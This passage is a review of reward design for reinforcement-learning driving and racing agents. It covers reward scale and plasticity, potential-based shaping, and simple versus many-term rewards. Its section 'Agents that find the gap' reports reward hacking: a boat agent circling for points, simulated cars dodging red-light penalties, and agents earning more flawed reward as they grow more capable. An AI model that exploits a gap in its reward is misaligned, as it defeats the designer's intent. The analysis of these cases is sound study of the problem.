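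They tested this by multiplying the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, but performance did not change significantly. Adding 100 to every action value, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values, also made no significant difference. They concluded that the problem was that gap sizes differed greatly between states, and they measured this variation by the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap.

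The measure separates range from scale. If the best action's only advantage is one extra metre per second, the gaps under squared speed are 11 at 5 metres per second and 59 at 29. Their base-10 logarithms are 1.04 and 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Dividing the reward by 900 subtracts 2.95 from both logarithms and leaves the deviation unchanged. Under plain speed, both gaps are 1, so the deviation is zero.

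When van Seijen and colleagues had the agent learn logarithms of values, the gaps became more even and the agent did well with lower discount factors, which supports their explanation. The agent had done well at every discount factor when it kept a separate estimate for each state, so uneven gaps seem to do harm only when states share weights. These results may not fully apply to squared speed, because the gaps in the chain were uneven due to discounting, which shrinks a distant reward, and a policy counted as a success only if it was right in all 50 states.

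### Large averages and loss of plasticity

Under squared speed, a car that drives well has a high value almost everywhere. On an open road where the value is 90,000, driving one step at 20 metres per second instead of 30 lowers the return by 500. The network has to represent a large number that hardly varies, plus the small differences that should guide the driving.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that training on targets with a large average can make a network lose plasticity, meaning that it can no longer reduce its loss as effectively as a freshly initialised one. They trained networks to output random numbers for images of handwritten digits, with the same constant added to every target. They then trained the networks on new random targets, either with the same constant added or centred on zero. The larger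 the constant in the first stage, the worse the networks learned the new targets. The task did not change during the first stage, so a large average was enough to cause the damage.

Lyle and colleagues attribute most of this to how the network stores the constant. One direction in its internal features represents the constant and becomes much larger than the features that distinguish one image from another. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the damage but did not remove it. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a second mechanism, in which badly predicted large targets produce large squared errors, and the resulting gradients can make the weights grow quickly.

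A related test in *Stop Regressing* (2024) raised the constant in stages, much as an agent's targets rise when it improves. At each stage, a network had 5,000 Adam updates to fit a new function plus the constant. The added constant should not make the function harder to learn, but networks trained with a squared-error loss gradually lost the ability to fit new targets quickly. Networks trained to classify which range the target falls in lost less of this ability. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the finding of Lyle and colleagues and treats diverging Q-values as one mechanism that may cause severe plasticity loss.

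Squaring the speed does not clearly make this worse. The one slow step reduces a value of 90,000 by 500 under squared speed and a value of 3,000 by 10 under plain speed, so the useful difference is a larger share of the value under squared speed. Dividing the rewards should help if the absolute size of the average causes the problem. It will not help if the cause is the average's size relative to the differences. In that case subtracting a constant might help, at the risk of making crashes attractive. The digit experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it raised the constant while the differences between targets stayed the same.

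Tests on complete agents show that an offset can hurt. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks that never end, where a constant does not change the ranking of policies. It tested SAC, two other actor-critic methods (DDPG and TD3), and PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in one update. All four did much worse, even with the added 100 removed from their scores. With γ = 0.99, the offset adds 10,000 to every value. Subtracting 100 from every reward instead gave similar results, so the harm did not come from making untried actions look better or worse than they were. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt all four. This makes the value of a constant reward ten times larger, but it also gives distant rewards more weight, so the size of the values may not be the only cause.

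High values may also disturb learning when they first appear in training. In *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic*, Faust, Maraqten and colleagues (2024) trained SAC to swing up a double pendulum. With a positive reward for being near the goal, the first successful swing-up suddenly changed the Q-values of all the states before it, and the policy often got worse afterwards. Learning was much more stable with a reward that was zero at the goal and negative elsewhere. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the sign made the difference. Training a racing car might be disrupted in a similar way after its first clean lap.

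### Experiments that change the scale

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known early test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They multiplied the rewards of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, by various constants and trained DDPG on each version, with and without layer normalisation. Earlier papers had often used a multiplier of 0.1. In HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well across the two robots. Otherwise, the results were inconsistent between robots and between multipliers, and they also changed with layer normalisation.

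Some of the inconsistency may be chance, because each result came from only five training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Henderson and colleagues ran another algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that differed significantly. The failure with tiny rewards is easier to trust because it fits the mechanisms above. Their critic also had a fixed penalty on large weights, which has more influence when the errors are small.

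Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, came closer to separating the effects of scale and range. They trained PPO agents to defend a simulated computer network whose original penalties were 0.1, 1 and 10, and scored every agent with those penalties. They did 15 training runs per attacker for each version of the penalties.

| Penalties in training | Score against an attacker who knows the network | Score against an attacker who explores it |
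|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1, 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10, 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10, 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

The differences in final score were not significant against the attacker who knew the network, although the agent with the smallest penalties learned more slowly. Dividing all the penalties by ten made the agent perform much worse against the exploring attacker. Bates and colleagues suggest that small, rare penalties give too weak a signal. Their PPO also had an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.01, which probably had more influence once the penalties shrank.

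The last two rows have the same largest penalty but different ratios between penalties, and their scores against the exploring attacker differ greatly. So the range seems to matter separately from the scale. But changing the ratios also changes what the agent should prefer, so part of the drop could come from a different best policy rather than from harder learning.

PPO and Q-learning with neural networks were still sensitive to reward scale in 2025. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained DDQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. Dividing the rewards by the size of the search problem, which is a constant multiplier for any one size, raised the hit rate for good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 at size 100, but the agent found its best policies early and then drifted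 away from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) repeated the comparison and added PPO. With the original rewards, PPO failed even on the smallest problem, size 50, although the program normalised its advantages, the numbers that compare each action with the average. Normalising the advantages rescales what the actor learns from but leaves the critic's targets as large as before.

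The most detailed recent results for SAC come from Lee and colleagues, who changed the reward scale gradually during training. They increased or decreased the reward multiplier by a fixed percentage every 100,000 steps, and always tested the agent on the original rewards. The scores below are averages over eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. On each task, the worst method they compared scores 0 and the best scores 100.

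| Change per 100,000 steps | Multiplier after 3 million steps | SAC's score |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0.55 | 36.8 |
| 0% | 1 | 68.6 |
| 1% | 1.35 | 79.8 |
| 2% | 1.81 | 81.3 |
| 3% | 2.43 | 71.5 |
| 5% | 4.32 | 71.5 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 46.6 |

SAC lost nearly half its score when the rewards drifted down by less than half. A constant multiplier of 0.55 might do much less harm, because drift also changes how much weight recent experience gets. Stored steps keep the reward they had when the agent took them, so growing rewards give recent experience more weight and shrinking rewards give it less. When Lee and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and sampled recent steps more often, SAC scored 76.8, which suggests that recency explains much of the gain from growing the rewards by 2%. Increasing the learning rate by 2% at the same intervals lowered the score to 59.2, so larger updates alone do not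 explain the gain.

With TD3, 2% growth modestly improved learning on seven of the eight tasks, while final scores improved less and less consistently. TD3 has no temperature, and Lee and colleagues think SAC's larger gains may partly reflect how its temperature interacts with the reward scale. The best rate also varied by task. Hopper did best at 10%, although that rate gave SAC its second-lowest average across all eight tasks.

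## The case for writing the designer's intent into the reward

A better scale can help an agent find the best policy under a squared-speed reward, but that policy may still be one that nobody wants. Knox and colleagues start from this problem. In their view, a reward should rank drives as the people with a stake in them would, and this matters more than how fast an agent learns.

The strongest argument for writing the designer's intent into the reward is that the agent learns of that intent only through the return. If a crash earns a higher return than a safe drive, a better algorithm will find the crash sooner. The designer may not notice, because the return rises during training as it should.

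Their rule is to reward outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. A designer who cares about collisions should penalize collisions rather than lane changes, since a driver sometimes changes lanes to avoid a collision.

### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues turn this into eight checks, most of which need only pencil and paper. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table is flawed, and failing any of the others is a warning.

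| Check | What to look for | Squared speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Fails, if the aim is a fast lap |
| Preference order | Two drives that people would rank the other way round | Fails: crashing halfway beats staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving is no better than staying parked | Fails: no crash rate is too high |
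| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | Circling, where there is room for it |
| Missing outcomes | Results that matter but that no term measures | Direction, damage, finishing |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same result | Passes, having only one term |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the agent drives well | Depends on how the designer chose it |
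| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, termination or length of a step | Serious, because these can decide whether crashing is the best policy |

For the checks on order and risk, they compare three outcomes for a car: crashing halfway to its destination, staying parked, and arriving. They add up the rewards without discounting. The table shows two of their examples and the same calculation for squared speed, assuming a steady 20 metres per second and five time steps per second.

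| Reward | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward of CARLA, a city driving simulator (1 km) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A reward for crossing an intersection (20 m) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Squared speed (1 km) | 50,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

CARLA's reward already includes progress, collision damage and staying in lane, but its weights still give the crash a higher score than the parked car. Each metre of progress adds 1, while total damage subtracts 0.00002, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

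Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare a crash with a parked car, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

The intersection reward is one of the two that got the order right, so the next thing to ask is how much risk it tolerates. Let p be the probability of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same return:

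−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835

Under this reward, driving is better than staying put unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six, or roughly once every 110 metres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving is better until the car crashes about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does.

When the reward is squared speed, the crash penalty must exceed 50,000, the reward for 125 fast steps, to rank the crash below the parked car. If the designer will accept no more than one crash in 10,000 such drives, the penalty has to be about a billion. That is 2.5 million times the reward for a fast step, so correcting the ranking this way makes the numerical range far worse. Knox and colleagues also concede that a heavy penalty can teach an agent that drives poorly not to drive at all. They suggest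 starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true weight as the agent improves.

Knox and colleagues don't hold racing games to the safety standards of real roads. A game designer might well prefer a car that crashes on the third lap to one that never leaves the starting line. The checks still apply, but they have to use that designer's ranking.

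### Progress, lanes and penalties that grow with speed

The Gran Turismo Sport reward of Fuchs and colleagues shows how little a designer may need to add. Its two terms are

reward = progress − c × speed², where the second term applies only while the car touches a wall

Progress is the distance gained along the centre line since the last step. It is a proxy for lap time, which arrives too late and too rarely to show which action helped. The wall term is a penalty proportional to the car's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times its squared speed, so hitting the wall twice as fast incurs four times the penalty.

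Fuchs and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for touching the wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still. A likely reason is that slowing down doesn't reduce a fixed penalty unless the car avoids the wall altogether, whereas with the squared term each reduction in speed lowers the penalty for contact.

The penalty is modest. With c set to 0.0005, a car scraping the wall at 50 metres per second loses a quarter of what it earns for progress, assuming progress is in metres and speed in metres per second. With this reward, the agent beat the best human lap on all three combinations of car and track. On one, it took 75.913 seconds, compared with 76.062 for the fastest of 52,303 players. These were time trials without other cars, so the designer's intent was simple.

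Other designers also penalise collisions more at higher speeds. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists eight terms in the reward of GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, which has beaten top human players. One is a penalty for at-fault collisions, equal to the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a milder version for city traffic, in which a collision at 10 metres per second carries twice the penalty of one at a standstill.

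A designer can also add terms for the car's position on the road. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a realistic rally game. An earlier reward paid for speed in the direction of the road, v cos α, where α is the angle between the car's heading and the road. Cars trained on it slid along the guard rail, which points the same way as the road. Jaritz and colleagues subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

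R = v(cos α − d)

On a single track, the distance term cut hits by three quarters, from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, while average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. Neither reward contains a penalty for hitting anything. Hits also became rarer as training went on, which Jaritz and colleagues attribute to the speed a car loses in a collision, so the loss of future reward also discouraged hits.

Rewarding the rally car for staying in the middle of the road also ruled out good racing. A fast driver enters a bend from the outside, cuts to the inside and moves back out, and the Gran Turismo agent learned to do this without a demonstration. The rally car kept to the middle. Knox and colleagues count this as a loophole, because the designers wanted fast driving but the agent received more reward for staying central.

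*Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021) compared several rewards on a simulated one-tenth-scale car. Every agent received 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. All but one also received a racing reward at each step for distance covered, for speed along a reference line minus distance from it, or for steering as little as possible. The reference was either the centre line or a precomputed line with the gentlest possible bends. Each agent drove 1,000 laps with obstacles in random places.

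| Racing reward | Lap without obstacles | Lap with obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Distance, gentlest line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and position, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and position, gentlest line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Least steering | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

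Every racing reward made the car faster. The fastest agent, which was rewarded for speed and position relative to the gentlest line, also crashed most often, on 57 laps in 1,000. But when the same type of reward used the centre line as its reference, the agent lapped 1.7 seconds faster than the agent with no racing reward and was about as safe, completing one more lap.

I would be careful about carrying these numbers over to squared speed.

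The network in these tests only corrected the steering of a program that already followed a good line, so no agent had to learn to race from scratch.

### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Jaritz's distance term made learning faster as well as safer, and a designer may want such a hint without its effect on the best policy. Potential-based shaping, the method of Ng, Harada and Russell, does this by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a state's score. Over a drive that starts in state s₀, the additions are

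[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If Φ is zero at terminal states, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, so every policy's return from s₀ falls by the same amount. Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the best action in each state doesn't change.

The earlier corner example shows what an agent gains from this. With γ = 0.9, braking for the corner earns 100 and leads to an open road worth 4,000, while holding speed earns 400 and ends in the wall. Give every state on the road a score of 2,000 and the state after a crash a score of zero. The immediate rewards become

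brake: 100 + 0.9 × 2,000 − 2,000 = −100

hold: 400 + 0.9 × 0 − 2,000 = −1,600

With the shaping, an agent whose estimates start at zero can tell that braking is better after trying each action once. Without it, the agent first had to learn something about the road ahead. The shaping subtracts 2,000 for the crash and 200 for every step the car survives. Discounted over an endless drive, the per-step penalties also total 2,000, so the crash penalty gives survival no net advantage and only makes the crash's disadvantage appear in the reward sooner.

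An arbitrary bonus lacks this balance. If the designer adds a reward of 1,000 each time the car passes a gate, intending to encourage progress, the car can collect it repeatedly by circling through the gate. With a potential, entering the high-scoring state adds γΦ, and leaving it on the next step subtracts Φ, which discounting reduces to γΦ, so the round trip gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell mention an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It was rewarded for getting closer but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in some environment.

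A penalty for distance from the middle of the road is not potential-based, because it applies again at every step the car spends near the edge. A designer could instead turn the distance into a potential. The car would then lose reward when it moved outwards and, apart from discounting, regain it when it returned to the middle.

Shaping cannot correct a bad ranking. If circling in a car park is the best policy under squared speed, it is still the best policy after shaping. Knox and colleagues therefore ask designers to write down the true reward first, keep any hints separate and report the return from both. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, for example to encourage overtaking or steering straight. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

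### Agents that find the gap

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a gap in its reward comes from a boat-racing game. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Amodei and Clark, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, where players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

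Even a much more careful reward can leave a gap. Sisask and colleagues trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a red stop line. The stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators define running a red light differently.

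*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines how gaps between the reward and the designer's intent change as agents become more capable. The researchers trained agents on flawed rewards in four settings, including road traffic and blood sugar control, and varied the size of the network, the length of training and how finely the agent could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, but larger networks held them on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and gave the waiting cars very long journeys.

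This supports Knox's argument more directly than CoastRunners does, because the reward stayed the same and only the agent's ability changed. The driving results from 2026 are less clear. Sisask and colleagues compared two networks, and the one that completed more routes also ran more red lights on all three benchmarks. They examined the causes of the violations only for that network, and found that few were exploits. Gigaflow, an earlier system whose network is about ten times larger, ran very few red lights with what Sisask and colleagues believe is a similar reward, so greater ability evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will exploit a gap in its reward.

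### Weights, conflicts and automated design

When a reward has several terms, the designer has to choose their weights. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent drove well. Evans and colleagues also tuned their weights by hand. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used for the tuning. A comparison between algorithms would then favour the one the designer tuned with.

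More reward terms also mean more conflicts between them. The rally car's position term worked against its speed, and a penalty for harsh braking would work against avoiding a collision. Knox and colleagues accept conflicts between real outcomes, since a correctly weighted reward should trade one against another. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The paper on CaRL, a driving method built on a simple reward, criticizes many-term rewards much more strongly.

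Some intentions are hard to express as a reward term, whatever its weight. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Sisask and colleagues left out a reward for yielding at stop lines partly because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. They also have no general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded and suggest learning one from human driving.

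Ma and colleagues automated some of this work. They gave a language model a one-sentence goal, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions, including the weights. A filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each. A model that can interpret video compared the agents in pairs and picked the best, and a person commented on its driving before the next round. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent for longer.

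They ran the whole process ten times and tested the final agents in races, each starting last against 19 of the game's own drivers. To count as valid, an agent had to keep its collisions and its time off the course within limits taken from GT Sophy. They needed the off-course limit because some agents gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
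|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An automated search can match a reward that experts refined over years, at least for one car on one track, but it still needed a person to write the comments. When a model wrote them instead, seven of the ten final agents broke the limits, so the weak point was the part of the intent about fair and legal driving. The video model judged fairly well, agreeing with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

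The search is still open to the objection about trial and error, because it is trial and error at a larger scale. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers test rewards in short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. This system does the same, with 300 epochs for each trial and 1,500 for the final agent. The search also takes a lot of computing time. A full training run took about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, so the 20 shorter trials in each search amount to about 40 days on the same equipment.

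The language model also did not solve the problem of weights. Ma and colleagues found that changing only the weights of almost any generated reward could make it agree closely with their best one. They adjusted two poor rewards this way and trained new agents on them. One agent finished higher than before but had more collisions, even though its new reward agreed almost perfectly with the best one.

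## The case for a simple reward for speed or progress

Other researchers avoid the problem of choosing weights by using very few reward terms. They reward one thing close to the goal, end the episode or cut the reward when the car does something unacceptable, and let the car learn the rest from experience.

The best argument for a simple reward is that every extra term reflects the designer's opinion about how to drive, which may be wrong. For example, a distance term kept the rally car of Jaritz and colleagues off the racing line. The extra terms may also be unnecessary if the agent can learn that crashing reduces its future reward.

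### A real car and a toy one

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric Renault to drive on a real road, using one forward-facing camera and a reward equal to the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took control and the episode ended. Without discounting, the return would be the distance the car covers before the driver takes over, but they used γ = 0.9, so rewards far in the future counted for little.

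"Learning to Drive in a Day" rejected a reward for staying near the middle of the lane, because it would have limited the car's driving to the intuition of whoever wrote the reward. The table shows the paper's best results on 250 metres of private road.

| Driver | Training episodes | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | 11 |
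| Agent using raw images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Agent using compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

Eleven episodes is remarkably few, but the task was easy. The road had no traffic, and going above 10 km/h also ended the episode. Under that limit, even the square of the speed in metres per second would have stayed below 8, so the range of a squared-speed reward could hardly have caused trouble.

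The reward was simple partly because a person sat in the car and judged the driving. In a simulator, the designer has to write that judgement as a rule for ending the episode.

Kendall and colleagues did not think their reward would be enough to train a superhuman driver. It doesn't include a destination, and an agent might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. Takeovers also become rarer as the agent improves, so the agent gets less information about its mistakes.

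In *MicroRacer*, Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) used speed as the main reward in a small racing simulator for students. The simulator generates a new track for every episode, and the agent gets a negative reward if it fails by leaving the track or driving too slowly. They argue that speed is the natural reward when the aim is to go as fast as possible, and that ad-hoc rewards can push an agent towards inferior strategies. They limited what the car can observe to discourage students from inventing such rewards.

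They trained six agents with this reward, using five algorithms and a variant of DDPG that adds noise to the network's weights. One of the algorithms, DSAC, is a version of SAC that learns the distribution of returns as well as their average. Each agent then drove 100 test episodes.

| Algorithm | Episodes completed, average | Episodes completed, best agent | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 69 | 79 | 0.29 |
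| TD3 | 54 | 80 | 0.26 |
| DDPG | 38 | 90 | 0.34 |
| DSAC | 37 | 75 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 37 | 62 | 0.23 |
| DDPG with noisy weights | 18 | 39 | 0.30 |

Agents trained with the same reward varied widely in performance. Even with one algorithm, DDPG, the average agent finished 38 episodes and the best finished 90. Agents often abruptly lost what they had learned earlier in training. The ranking of the algorithms is rough, since PPO trained for 600 episodes and the others for 50,000 steps. Asperti and Del Brutto also give the number of training runs as ten in one place and five in another. They did not compare speed with a more elaborate reward, so their results can't show that elaborate rewards bias an agent.

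### Speed has no direction

In both experiments, leaving the lane or the track ended the episode, so the car had little chance to earn reward by driving somewhere useless. But in an open space, a car rewarded for speed or squared speed can earn as much by circling as by racing. A reward for progress along a route removes the incentive to circle.

A designer can also make a speed reward depend on direction. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper, uses a term equal to the car's speed divided by 80 km/h, which counts only while the car is driving the correct way. The reward has a separate term for distance gained along the lane.

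CarRacing, an older simulator that Asperti and Del Brutto discuss, divides 1,000 points equally among the tiles of the track and subtracts 0.1 per frame. A car that visits every tile in 1,000 frames scores 900. A car that circles over the same few tiles earns nothing for revisiting them and keeps losing 0.1 points per frame.

### Route completion in city traffic

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, point out that earlier rewards for speed, with termination on an infraction, had succeeded only on roads without other traffic. Once other cars were present, researchers found that such rewards gave the agent too little guidance, and they turned to sums of many terms. CaRL goes back to a single source of reward, in the city simulator CARLA:

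reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅ − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 while the car obeys a rule. T is a penalty that applies only when the episode ends.

| What the car does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Drifts from the lane centre, outside intersections | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
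| Speeds | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Comes within a second of a collision | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaks any of six comfort limits | Factor falls to as little as 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Collides or runs a red light | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays 30 metres from the route or stands still for 90 seconds | Episode ends, T = 0 |

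On a 1-kilometre route, a car driving at 10 metres per second, with ten steps a second, completes 0.1% of the route in each step and earns a reward of 0.1. If the car is 4 km/h over the speed limit, it earns 0.05 per step. If it has also broken three comfort limits, it earns 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The total reward over the route can never exceed 100, so the car cannot keep collecting reward forever by repeating a loop.

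This reward fails the first check in Knox and colleagues' comparisons of drives because it ranks crashing above staying parked. A car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49, a parked car earns 0, and a car that arrives earns 100. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty, T, small so that an untrained car does not learn to stay parked. The loss of future reward deters crashing more than T does. With their discount factor of 0.99, a car in the middle of the route at a steady 10 metres per second can expect a return of about 10, which is ten times T.

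Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, as it does with other rewards for progress. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start of the route is about 10 for a car travelling at 10 metres per second and 19.9 for one travelling at 20 metres per second, if both speeds are legal.

The simplicity of this reward is open to question, since it has five factors and six ways to end an episode. One factor favours the lane centre, as the rally reward did. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the agent ignored the lanes without it. The reward therefore contains a good deal of the designer's intent. CaRL differs from most earlier designs in that the car can earn reward only by making progress.

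### How a sum can teach a car to stand still

Roach, the most popular earlier agent for CARLA, receives a reward that adds up terms for speed, position and heading. A hand-written program sets the target for each. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed at every step and takes no risk. Some Roach agents therefore learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again. Most stopped doing this later in training but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

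A simplified example shows why adding terms encourages this sort of behaviour. Suppose a car can earn up to 1 each for speed, position and heading. A car parked neatly in its lane earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A beginner who drives at full speed but wanders might earn 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, and will soon crash. Parking looks better until the agent learns to steer, which it can't learn while parked. If the designer multiplies the three numbers instead, the parked car earns 0 and the beginner earns 0.16.

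Parking is then a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that oversimplified rewards can trap agents in local optima. Jaeger and colleagues say the same of complicated rewards, and both claims can be true. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that consists only of a penalty for collisions, under which PPO settled at almost zero speed. Standing still is the best the agent can do under that reward because it is not rewarded for driving, so even a simple reward needs a term for progress.

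The claim about scale concerns mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps over which the program averages the gradient for one update. A larger mini-batch makes the gradient less noisy and lets more simulators run in parallel. But Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the noise is useful when a reward has local optima, because it can help the policy escape them.

They tested this by training PPO on both rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps. They measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The table also includes their runs with other settings and more data. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs.

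| Reward | Steps of experience | Mini-batch | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, original settings | 10 million | 256 | 22 ± 14 |
| Roach, settings borrowed from Atari games | 10 million | 256 | 34 ± 7 |
| Roach, Atari settings | 10 million | 1,024 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, Atari settings | 10 million | 256 | 21 ± 11 |
| CaRL, Atari settings | 10 million | 1,024 | 38 ± 3 |
| CaRL, wider view of the traffic and other changes | 10 million | 1,024 | 31 ± 7 |
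| CaRL, wider view and other changes | 300 million | 16,384 | 64 ± 2 |

With the small mini-batch, the many-term reward scored 13 points higher than the simple one, as the earlier researchers would have expected. With the larger mini-batch, the many-term reward's score collapsed, while the simple reward's score rose by 17 points. On many routes, the Roach agent did not drive.

The collapse may also have been due to too few updates. With the total experience fixed, making the mini-batch four times as large cuts the number of updates to a quarter, from about 156,000 to 39,000 with the listed settings. When training stopped, the Roach agent had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so it may have been escaping the local optimum. The simple reward did better despite the same cut in updates, which supports the local-optimum explanation. A longer run with Roach's reward would have helped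 to separate the two explanations.

### The reward or the data?

The final CaRL agent scored 64 and the original Roach agent 22, but the reward accounts for only part of that difference. Better settings alone raised Roach's score to 34. When agents were trained for 10 million steps with the mini-batch size that suited each reward, Roach's reward scored 34 and CaRL's 38, a small difference relative to the standard deviations.

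The largest gain, 33 points, came when Jaeger and colleagues increased the data thirtyfold and the mini-batch size sixteenfold together. Both the reward and the scale of training have changed since the earlier work on empty roads, and their effects are hard to separate. The simple reward made large mini-batches usable, and large mini-batches made it practical to collect 300 million steps in a week on one machine. We don't know how well Roach's reward would have worked with 300 million steps and small mini-batches, though such a run would have taken much longer.

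CaRL did well against other methods on the same routes, but it did not come first. PlanT, which learns by imitation, scored 62. PDM-Lite, a program of hand-written rules, scored 73, but it receives details of the dangerous situations ahead that no real car would have. Think2Drive, another reinforcement learning agent, scored only 7. That score deserves some caution because Think2Drive's code was not public, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild it.

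### A many-term reward that did scale

The same paper provides the best evidence against a general rule that many-term rewards don't scale. Jaeger and colleagues also trained agents in nuPlan, a simulator built from 15-second recordings of real traffic. A car there could finish its route early, after which crashing no longer reduced its reward. They therefore added a constant bonus for every step survived, which made up 60 of the 100 points available over a full episode.

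| Method in nuPlan | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
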